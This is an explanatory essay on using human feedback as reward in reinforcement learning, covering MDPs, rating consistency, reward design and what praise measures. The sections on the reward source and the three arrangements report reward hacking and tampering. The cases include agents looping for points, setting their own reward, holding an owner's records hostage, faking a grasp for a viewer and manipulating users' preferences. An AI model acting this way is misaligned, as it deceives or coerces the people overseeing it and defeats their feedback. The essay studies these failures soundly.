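# Human-supplied reward signals as a basis for value alignment in reinforcement learning

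## What is reward, and where does the standard model say it comes from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number called reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number. This is fairly easy for a video game, because the game already keeps score.

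Most of what people want from a machine has no ready-made score. Nobody has a formula for how well an email was answered, for example, or how helpful a household robot is. One proposal is to let people supply the reward themselves, by pressing a button, giving marks or saying which of two attempts they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes applications in games, robotics, image generation and the fine-tuning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The larger hope is that an agent that maximises this reward will end up pursuing what those people value, a goal researchers call value alignment. Whether human-supplied reward can achieve this depends on what reward is and where it comes from.

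### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduces MDPs in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where one example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

The robot runs on a battery, and its control system distinguishes only two states, high charge and low charge. In either state, the available actions include searching for cans and standing still to wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, the robot can also drive home and recharge. A transition is one time step in which the agent starts in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s'. The same state and action can lead to different transitions. For example, if the robot searches on a low battery, it may end the step with some charge left, or it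 may run flat and need to be rescued.

An MDP has five ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance of arriving in s' after taking a in s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s'), which assigns a number to every transition;
- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Kaufmann and colleagues write the reward function as R(s, a), while *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses R(s, a, s'), which includes the next state. The longer form suits the robot better, since a search that ends with the robot needing rescue should not earn the same reward as a successful one. In both forms, reward measures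 how good a transition is in itself, apart from what it leads to.

In the textbook, the reward is +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. Suppose that a search brings in three cans on average, waiting brings in one, and recharging brings in none. Suppose also that a search begun on a high battery is equally likely to leave it high or low, and that a search begun on a low battery drains it completely half the time. When the battery is drained, the robot collects nothing and its rescuers recharge it.

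A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". The return is the sum of rewards over time, each discounted by a further factor of γ per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant ones weigh almost as much as the near ones. The value of a state is the return expected from that state onward under a given policy. With γ = 0.9, the robot's two values satisfy two equations:

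v(high) = 3 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

Each equation adds the expected reward for this step to the discounted value of the robot's next state. Solving them gives values of about 20.69 for a high battery and 18.62 for a low one.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. It equals the return expected if the robot takes that action once and then goes back to following its policy, minus the value of the state.

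| Action on a low battery | Expected reward | Expected return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge (the policy) | 0 | 18.62 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 17.76 | −0.86 |
| Search | 0 | 17.69 | −0.93 |

Waiting has the highest reward in the table but is still a mistake, because it leaves the robot's battery as low as before. Recharging has zero reward but is the best action, while searching has the same expected reward and is the worst. The ranking of the three actions can therefore differ depending on whether they are compared by reward, return or advantage, so it matters a good deal which of these a given number represents. The learning algorithm takes reward as input and calculates the other two from it.

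### The reward problem

The MDP takes the reward function R as given. Mathewson (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, complains in the workshop paper *The Reward Problem* that most research does the same. He distinguishes the "RL problem" of how to maximise a reward signal efficiently once one has it from the "reward problem" of where the signal comes from.

He says that reward comes from people in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the people who wrote the simulation also wrote the rule that gives more reward the longer the pole stays upright. DeepMind's Go program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Even this reward, which seems to need no designer, required programmers to choose a computable definition of a finished game, because the rule sets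 of Go disagree in rare cases. For the video game Dota 2, researchers at OpenAI combined many signals from the game and weighted them by their own sense of what mattered, which they corrected in light of results. Training took about ten times as long when they rewarded only winning and losing.

His most instructive case is the racing game Gran Turismo. Sony's researchers rewarded their agent for progress around the track. When an opponent ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward for progress without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for overtaking.

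The reward signal is the number the learning algorithm receives. The true reward is the reward that would express what the person wants, whether or not anyone can state it. Sony first rewarded its agent for progress around a track, but it wanted an agent that wins races. Sutton and Barto, whose "reward hypothesis" treats every goal as maximising expected total reward, similarly warn that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game.

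The reward source is whatever produces the reward signal. It can be a program, a sensor, a learned model or a person. In Mathewson's four examples, the source is a program, and people also programmed the environment. But "we do not program the world," he writes, and he expects people to keep supplying the reward for agents that work outside games, through ratings, comparisons, instructions and similar feedback. He adds that people are sometimes noisy, lazy or inconsistent, which is why developers often train a model on their feedback, called a reward model, to supply the signal. Human-supplied reward is a reward signal that comes from a person's feedback, either directly or through a reward model. The rater is the person whose feedback goes into the training.

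### Two senses of "outside"

The source of reward is usually described as "outside", relative to the agent and the world it acts in. "Outside" has two senses here, and the difference between them hardly matters unless the source is a person.

In one sense, reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. That includes a robot's motors and sensors, although they are inside its body, and the computation of its reward, even if it runs on the robot's own hardware. They place the reward there because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still face a hard problem. This view is still taught, for example in *Principles of Robot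 Autonomy* (2026), where the agent receives a scalar reward from the environment at each time step.

This sense of the word rules out less than one might think, because the agent acts on its environment and may be able to change with some effort what it cannot change arbitrarily. The can-collecting robot, for example, cannot change a can's position at will, but its job is to move cans. The boundary between agent and environment is also partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto allow it to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that value functions depend on this choice, for instance on whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or of its environment.

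The other sense comes from the formal model, in which R is a fixed function. Actions change the state and so determine which of R's values comes up, but they cannot change R itself. The robot can bring about a transition worth +3, but it cannot set the value of a rescue. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments researchers use for training, makes the same separation by defining the environment as the immutable laws of the world and a task as something that adds a goal and a reward function. A single environment can then support endless tasks with different rewards. On this view, the source of reward is outside the world the agent acts on.

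In the DeepMind report *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the agent has no influence over the feedback, so the reward it observes always matches the true reward. The assumption is usually harmless for a program that scores a simulated game, because the score counter lies outside the agent and, barring bugs, no move in the game lets the agent edit it.

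A person who supplies reward can be outside the agent and still be influenced by it. Sutton and Barto's examples of possible rewards include a negative one for the soda-can robot "when somebody yells at it". The robot has no direct control over anyone's voice, so the person who yells is outside the agent by the textbook's rule. But she works in the office the robot drives around in. The robot can reduce the yelling by bumping into fewer things, or by bumping into them in rooms where nobody is listening. Both policies improve the reward signal, but people wanted only the first.

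Including the office worker in the state would, in a sense, save the formal model. The state would then cover where she is, what she has noticed and how patient she feels. The Markov property requires this anyway, since all of it affects what happens next. R becomes a fixed function again, with a negative value for every transition in which she yells. But this R measures whether she yells, while the robot's job was to collect cans without wrecking the office. A fixed R no longer guarantees much, because the robot can change the facts that determine whether she yells.

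Kumar and colleagues therefore distinguish the true reward in their formal model from a corruption function, which represents what happens to feedback on its way to the agent. The corruption function depends on the state of the world, including the user's state of mind. Their example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. But the assistant may still have done poorly by the true reward, which Kumar and colleagues tie to the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation.

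### Three arrangements for supplying reward

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sort reinforcement learning systems by where the reward comes from and examine how each arrangement can fail. Everitt, Hutter and two co-authors later replaced the report with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task. The 2018 version is still more useful for seeing where the person fits in each arrangement.

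It begins with a definition of alignment. The person has a true utility function, which scores whole histories of the world; it plays the part that the true reward plays here, summed over time. The agent has a utility function of its own, for most reinforcement learning agents the discounted sum of the reward signals it receives. Put both on a common scale, and evaluate the person's function given what the agent has observed. Misalignment is then the expected absolute difference between the two, under the behaviour the agent actually shows. From this Everitt and Hutter derive a simple bound:

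true value ≥ the agent's success by its own measure − misalignment

Here true value is the utility the person can expect from the agent. The bound guarantees more true value from a more capable agent only when misalignment is small. Large misalignment makes the bound uninformative, which does not mean the agent will do harm. Everitt and Hutter remark that most AI systems of their day had reward functions nobody would want optimised to the extreme, but were still useful because their abilities were limited. They did not expect this to hold for highly intelligent systems.

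In the first arrangement the reward function is preprogrammed, meaning that the designers finish it before the agent starts work and do not correct it afterwards. This includes Mathewson's games and any function that a machine has learned from demonstrations, provided that the learning stops before the agent starts. Value alignment then requires the designers to know in advance what they want and to express it correctly in code, using only what the agent's sensors will pick up. The function must also leave the agent no way to earn high reward without doing what the designers want. In one of the report's real cases, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored more by circling through the same few targets, crashing into other boats, than by racing. In a hypothetical case, a program that administers a computer system discovers the variable in memory that holds its own reward and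 sets it to an enormous number.

In the second arrangement, a human replaces the program as the external reward function. The person watches the agent and gives the reward directly, for instance with a remote control that has a thumbs-up button worth 1 and a thumbs-down button worth 0. This removes the risk of misprogramming the reward function, but value alignment now requires the person to see what really happened, judge it correctly and report the judgement honestly, whatever the agent does. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose remote control responds only to its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum. Although the channel is secure and the owner knows exactly what is going on, the reward no longer reflects the owner's judgement of the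 robot's behaviour. In an actual experiment, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it looked to a human viewer as if it was holding the object. Everitt and Hutter conclude that this arrangement "offers more problems than solutions".

In the third case, the system learns its reward function interactively. A person supplies data, such as comparisons, demonstrations or ratings, to a reward model, which keeps learning as it turns them into a reward signal for the agent. If the data are only numbers and the model passes them along unchanged, this is the same as the thumbs-up button. The advantages over the button are richer data and the chance to correct the reward function after the agent has started.

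In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme around this arrangement. They observe that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want done. In their formal setup, the environment has no reward function. The user communicates intentions through a separate interaction protocol, and a solution is a policy whose behaviour accords with those intentions. The user need not comment on every step, because the reward model supplies rewards for the steps the user doesn't evaluate. The programme assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues consider one agent with one user, and set aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

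Value alignment here requires feedback that reflects what the person wants, a reward model that extends it correctly to situations nobody has rated, and an agent that does not interfere with the feedback. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the last requirement with a city government run by an AI that learns residents' preferences through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit preferences too, and is soon approving all of its own actions. Leike and colleagues' separate protocol does not by itself remove this possibility. Its formalism places the user outside the environment, but the city's residents live inside the environment where the AI acts.

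### The two objections

Everitt and Hutter recommend asking whether each component of a system could be wrong or misled, and whether the agent's actions could change it. Asking these questions about a person who supplies reward leads to two separate objections.

The objection from accuracy concerns the signal:

1. A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise the reward signal it receives.
2. This serves the person only if the signal matches the true reward closely enough.
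3. People cannot say accurately how much reward a particular transition deserves.
4. So an agent that learns from human-supplied reward will learn to pursue something other than what the person wants.

The objection from position concerns the source:

1. The standard model treats the reward source as something that no action of the agent can alter.
2. A person who gives feedback is part of the world the agent acts in.
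3. So some actions can raise the reward signal by changing what the person sees, believes, wants or dares to report, without any improvement in the task.
4. An agent that maximises the signal will learn to take such actions wherever they pay better than the task does.

Either objection could hold without the other. Suppose an owner would score every transition perfectly without interference. The objection from accuracy does not apply to her, but the robot could still corrupt her records. An office worker, on the other hand, might be impossible for the robot to deceive, charm or frighten, yet have no idea whether a trip to the charger deserves a 0 or a 5. Kumar and colleagues deliberately separate the two problems by assuming that the specified task captures what the user wants, so that they can study corrupted feedback by itself. The remedies also differ. Asking the office worker to compare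 two trips instead of scoring each one changes what she has to report, but it doesn't limit the robot's access to her.

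## Can a person put an accurate number on a single step?

In the textbook, the soda-can robot loses 3 points for every rescue. In a real office, somebody would have to choose that number, along with others for bumping into a chair, blocking a doorway or throwing away a half-full can. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Littman and his co-authors on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". People may be failing to find the right figure, or there may not be one.

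### When a right number exists

According to the reward hypothesis, maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can express any goal a person might have. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They represent a goal as a person's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories, since an agent can seldom be sure how its actions will turn out. A reward function that matches the preferences exists if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

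- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
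- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which does not depend on the histories.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every whole history a number, its utility u. One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, but that amount might depend on everything that came before. Temporal γ-indifference is what allows the number to belong to the step itself. If a history begins with transition t and continues as h, its utility is

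u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the transition, whatever comes before or after it. Bowling and colleagues also prove that r is unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward changes nothing, so there is no fact about whether a rescue deserves −3 or −6. There is a fact about whether a rescue is as bad as three cans are good. The right number for a step is therefore always a number relative to other steps.

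Some sensible goals cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current transition. Suppose that the robot drives through two corridors, one after the other, and the office staff want it to keep to the same side in both, but do not mind which side. If a reward function makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal, then left and right must be equally good choices in each corridor. But then "left, then right" is also optimal, which the staff do not want. This example adapts a proof by Abel and colleagues, which uses two states and two actions and an agent that should take a different action in each state.

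Any of the staff could tell good driving from bad here, but not by looking at the second corridor alone, because whether keeping left there is right depends on what the robot did earlier. Bowling and colleagues identify this as a breach of temporal γ-indifference and note that a richer state resolves it. Once the state records which side the robot chose first, every step has a correct number.

For each setting of several small environments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and computed whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that when only one policy is wanted, some reward function makes it optimal if it is deterministic and depends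 only on the state. But they caution that training in a complicated environment rarely reaches the optimum. The reward must therefore also rank the mediocre policies correctly, since the agent will usually end up with one of them.

Ranking every policy is a much stricter requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that when a person has several objectives, a single reward ranks policies correctly only if the person trades the objectives off at fixed rates. If an office manager puts safety strictly first and counts cans only to break ties, usually no reward function matches her ranking. The same is true in general for someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" causes trouble for a different reason. It concerns what the robot could have done as well as what it did.

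Critics of the reward hypothesis also question whether the axioms describe human values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that reward can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable options.

A person may be unable to say how much mercy is worth a given amount of justice without being indifferent between them, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several reward signals used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the corridor case, though a standard agent maximises only one signal. A related objection is that psychologists have repeatedly found people violating the axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond by separating the goal from the behaviour. Their theorem assumes that a person can state a goal rationally, even if she pursues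 it badly.

A correct set of reward values plausibly exists for collecting cans without wrecking the office, and for many similar tasks, if the state includes enough information. The objection from accuracy then depends on whether people can supply those values.

### What the numbers have to get right

A learning algorithm adds up rewards from different places and times. If a rater gives 7 points for a step in the kitchen and 7 for a step in the corridor, the algorithm treats them as equal, even if the rater gave them a week apart. So the rater needs to use one scale for all states and keep it consistent over time.

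A rater needs to get the size of each reward right as well as its sign. In the textbook's version, the robot should recharge when its battery is low, because searching brings in 3 cans half the time and leads to a rescue worth −3 the other half. If a lenient rater gives −1 for a rescue instead, the sign is still correct, but the expected reward for searching on a low battery rises from 0 to 1. The expected return rises from 17.69 to 18.69, just above the 18.62 for recharging. The robot will therefore start searching when its battery is low, and half of those searches will run the battery flat.

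*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same fault in language models that earn points for each checklist item their answers satisfy. In medical cases, correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care can earn as many points as reminding them to drink water. The reminder is far easier to produce, so maximising expected points does not favour the clinical judgement.

How much harm can small errors do? Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the standard answer. Suppose that every reward is wrong by at most e and everything else in the model is correct. The error in a policy's value is then at most

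e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

The agent chooses the policy that looks best under the wrong rewards. In the worst case, the rewards undervalue the truly best policy by this amount and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best by at most

2e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the denominator is 0.01 and the loss can reach 200 times the error on a single step.

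Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else. Standing idle is harmless and has a true reward of 0, but a rater gives it 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, idling forever is then worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1, so the agent learns to stand still. To prevent this, the rater's error on idling would have to stay below 0.01 if the goal is one step away, and below about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. A whole-number scale from 0 to 10, on which the goal deserves 10, is too coarse for this. Its lowest mark above zero corresponds to a reward of 0.1, which makes idling forever worth 10.

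The bound allows a loss of 10 for an error of 0.05, but the idle agent loses only 1 because the whole task is worth only 1. The loss can reach 10 with a different pair of jobs, one truly worth 0.1 a step and the other worth nothing. If a rater gives both 0.05, the agent has no reason to choose the better job and may lose 0.1 on every step forever.

An error in the reward does less damage when it is the same at every step and the task never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.05 to every step raises the value of every policy by 5 and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a task that ends at the goal, the same bonus, which a teacher might add as encouragement, gives the agent an incentive to delay finishing.

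### How steadily people score

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested how consistently people judge single steps. They filmed a robot arm trying to press a button and cut the film into three-second clips, each showing one movement. Half of the ninety workers, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, called each movement good or bad, and the other half gave it a mark from 0 to 10. Everyone judged 200 clips, and the second hundred were identical to the first. The researchers did not tell the workers this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand had not noticed.

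The table gives the average share of clips on which people agreed with their own earlier judgement. For comparison, the last column gives the agreement calculated for evenly spread random answers.

| Type of feedback | Agreement with self | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

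Yu and colleagues conclude that marks are about as consistent as simple good-or-bad labels if one allows small mismatches. The comparison is fair, but a tolerance of two points either way can cover five of the eleven marks. If 10 points stand for a reward of 1, two points are an error of 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of up to 40 out of a highest possible return of 100. The binary raters only had to say whether an arm was moving sensibly towards a button, yet they contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the clips.

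People's standards also shifted within a roughly half-hour session. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average judgement moved by more than 5% of the scale between the first hundred clips and the second. After correction for multiple tests, the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave marks and 15 of the 45 who gave binary feedback. Differences between people were larger. A typical participant who gave marks differed significantly from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for binary feedback.

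Still, the marks contained useful information. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter, STEADY, that sorts each person's marks into a favourable and an unfavourable group and then weights each mark by its position relative to the two groups. They trained a separate agent on each participant's feedback and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered marks scored on average 4.22 higher than those trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 higher than those trained on marks with only the midpoint subtracted. Marks therefore worked better than binary feedback only when the filter interpreted each one relative to the same person's other marks, rather than as a literal amount of reward.

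Another approach is to have people rate whole trajectories, which are stretches of behaviour many steps long, instead of single steps. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the ratings as classes for a model to predict, so nobody has to state an amount of reward. The model, rather than the person, then has to infer what each step contributed. In a later study of this kind of feedback, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of two simulated robots for about an hour. The researchers trained a separate reward function on 100 ratings from each person, which at least avoids mixing different people's scales.

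### Marking mathematics line by line

Single steps ought to be easiest to judge in mathematics, because a line of working either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 1,085,590 human labels on the steps of 101,599 solutions written by a language model. After discarding quality checks and unfinished work, they used the remaining labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, to train a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

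Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. They also chose hard material on purpose. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of verification methods, reports that about 95% of the data came from a phase in which the current model ranked several solutions to each problem and the labelers received the most convincing wrong ones.

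The labels proved useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes process reward models as more reliable than models trained on final outcomes. But each label records only whether a step is correct, so a routine piece of arithmetic can get the same label as the idea that solves the problem. Lightman's labelers never had to estimate how much more the idea was worth.

Researchers have since looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that most step labels now come either from people or from sampled continuations. In the sampling method, a program has the model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the answer is correct. This measures how promising the position is, so it is closer to a value than to a reward. *LeanPRM* gets its own labels from formal proof checking.

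People still audit the results, and agreement depends heavily on the kind of step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation* (2026), which studies a system that writes tests to expose software bugs, reports that researchers manually checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. The *PRO-Step* (2026) team checked 50 attempts by a system that answers questions by searching for documents, and they agreed with an AI labeler on 84% of steps. They also compared the labels with a frontier model's using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The team attributes the low figure for reasoning to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds "new useful information".

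Most work outside mathematics is hard to check, more like an intermediate thought than a final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when an agent acts in an environment, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

### Experts who write rewards by hand

Specialists who design reward functions may be better people to ask than crowdworkers, because they know what an algorithm will do with the numbers and can take as long as they like. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published papers on self-driving cars how they had arrived at their reward functions. They received descriptions of the process for eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum of features, trained an agent, looked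 at how it drove and then adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied.

This often produces a car that drives acceptably in the simulator, but the experts used the agent's behaviour to correct their numbers, so the result does not show that they knew what a step was worth. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that designers who work this way can overfit a reward function to the algorithm they are testing, so that it suits another algorithm less well. They also found experts specifying the wrong task. As in the idling example, the experts tended to weigh how good each state and action was on its own, while the algorithm maximised the sum of the rewards.

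Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to check a reward function. A person ranks sets of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same sets by the returns it gives them. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. They acknowledge that any fault in the person's ranking carries over to the coefficient. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who could see the coefficient while tuning rewards produced better reward functions and found the work less taxing, but tuning by hand remained laborious. The coefficient checks an expert's numbers against a ranking, which people may find easier to give than a score.

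### Whether the errors average out

A natural reply is that a reward model does not depend on any one judgement, and that with enough judgements, mistakes in one direction should offset mistakes in the other.

This is correct for random error. If raters' errors on a step are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.2, the mean of 400 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 / √400 = 0.01. Errors also partly cancel over a long trajectory, because raters overrate many steps and underrate many others. The bound of 2e / (1 − γ) describes the worst case, in which every error counts against the best policy, and this rarely happens with random errors.

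The agent seeks out steps with high ratings, including those rated too high by mistake. If a hundred harmless steps have a true reward of 0, and each is rated once with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest rating will be about 0.5. An agent that can repeat that step will do so. Averaging more ratings helps only if enough of them are for that step and they arrive before the agent has settled on it.

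Averaging more ratings does not remove systematic error. If everybody rates idling 0.05 too high, the average of a million ratings will also be 0.05 too high. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticize most methods for learning from human feedback for assuming that people are noisy but unbiased. They argue that feedback depends on the person's character and knowledge, the setting, and the interaction so far. A doctor may judge an AI system's information more cautiously than someone using a phone assistant, and a tired rater may judge differently from a fresh one.

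Yu's data contain both random and systematic error. A person who gives the same clip a 6 and later a 7 may be wavering, in which case more ratings would help. But of the 74 participants whose averages shifted, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter, so pooling their ratings would leave some of the upward drift in place. Pooling also gives the most influence to the people who use the widest range of marks, whether or not they judge best.

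*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how to tell noise from bias in a score. The study altered a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the scores changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, a rough measure of the noise. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the score by considerably more. Scoring the answers again with the same checklist would not remove this bias, and a model can learn to exploit it during training. Human raters may have a similar bias, since people who praise a step are often thinking of what they expect it to lead to.

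## When people praise a step, what are they measuring?

Suppose the soda-can robot, low on battery, turns towards its charger and someone in the office says "good". In the textbook example, the reward for this step is 0 because recharging collects no cans. An algorithm that records the praise as a reward of +1 is therefore wrong, though the person may have judged the step correctly. She may be reporting value, if she is thinking of the cans the robot will collect after recharging, or advantage, if she is comparing the trip with what the robot usually does. If the robot has always kept searching with a low battery, then with γ = 0.9 the low-battery state has a value of 13.5 and driving to the charger has a value of 14.85, so the trip has an advantage of 1.35. Once the robot recharges habitually, the same trip has an advantage of 0. She may also have no quantity in mind and just mean "yes,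 do that".

### Praise for the next action

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people teach a simulated robot in a kitchen. The teachers used the reward signal both to comment on what the robot had just done and to guide what it did next. Someone might praise the robot for facing a bowl because she wants it to pick the bowl up. A standard algorithm attributes the praise to the turn the robot just made, so the robot learns that facing the bowl is good in itself.

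The meaning of the signal can also change during a lesson. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed that people changed how they gave reward as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Some teachers use reward as encouragement, but do so less when they have a separate button for encouragement.

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so it could take guidance as well as feedback, and in a second study it learned better on several measures. In this kind of guidance, the teacher points to an object on the screen and the robot tries actions that lead to it (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). The improvement fits the idea that some of the earlier "reward" was advice, although the robot also had more information to learn from.

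### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested two accounts of how teachers use rewards. In the first, a teacher gives rewards as incentives and expects the learner to seek more of them. In the second, the teacher gives them as signals and expects the learner to work out which actions the teacher considers right. Both accounts fit someone teaching a dog a single step, such as pressing a lever, but they make different predictions when the task takes several steps.

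Suppose a dog has to walk along a garden path to the house, and its owner gives +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. The signal is clear, but a dog that maximises reward can step forward and back forever, gaining 0.5 each time. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

Suppose that the house is four steps away, that the last step also earns +1, and that the lesson ends there. With γ = 0.99, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94. Walking to and fro between the first two tiles is worth

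(1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²) = 0.505 / 0.0199 ≈ 25.4

The owner could get this dog to go into the house by penalizing a step back by more than 0.97, almost as much as she rewards a step forward. Or she could leave the penalty unchanged and give a reward of more than 24.6 for entering. Few people would guess either number, and she needs neither if the dog treats the rewards as signals.

In the first experiment, 39 online workers trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to follow a path to the house and keep out of the flowerbeds. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the worker responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The workers also judged whether a dog would welcome certain mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that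 a dog would benefit from. When Ho and colleagues computed the best policy for each worker's numbers with γ = 0.99, they found such loops for 38 workers. Yet the workers were not especially generous, as their average response over all the moves was −0.03.

Each dog in this experiment moved only once, so nobody could see a dog exploit a loop. Ho and colleagues therefore had 37 people each train one dog over eight "game days". The dog's improvement was scripted, though the teachers believed they had caused it. On the last day it walked a six-step loop along the path and back through the flowerbeds, and the teachers still gave it an average total of +0.67. Another 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. Their average total was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This loop had largely stopped earning a net reward, but the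 teachers were still giving about 0.43 for each correct step along the way, so other loops could still earn one.

The teachers also differed in what they praised. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second group may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first.

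The table lists four things a teacher's feedback might measure and shows what she would do in each case. It assumes that she values only the house and the flowerbeds for their own sake.

| What feedback reports | Correct step, untrained dog | Correct step, perfectly trained dog | Step back along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the tile reached | Positive | Positive | Positive |
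| Advantage over the dog's current policy | Positive | 0 | Negative |
| A message that the move is right or wrong | Positive | Positive | Negative |

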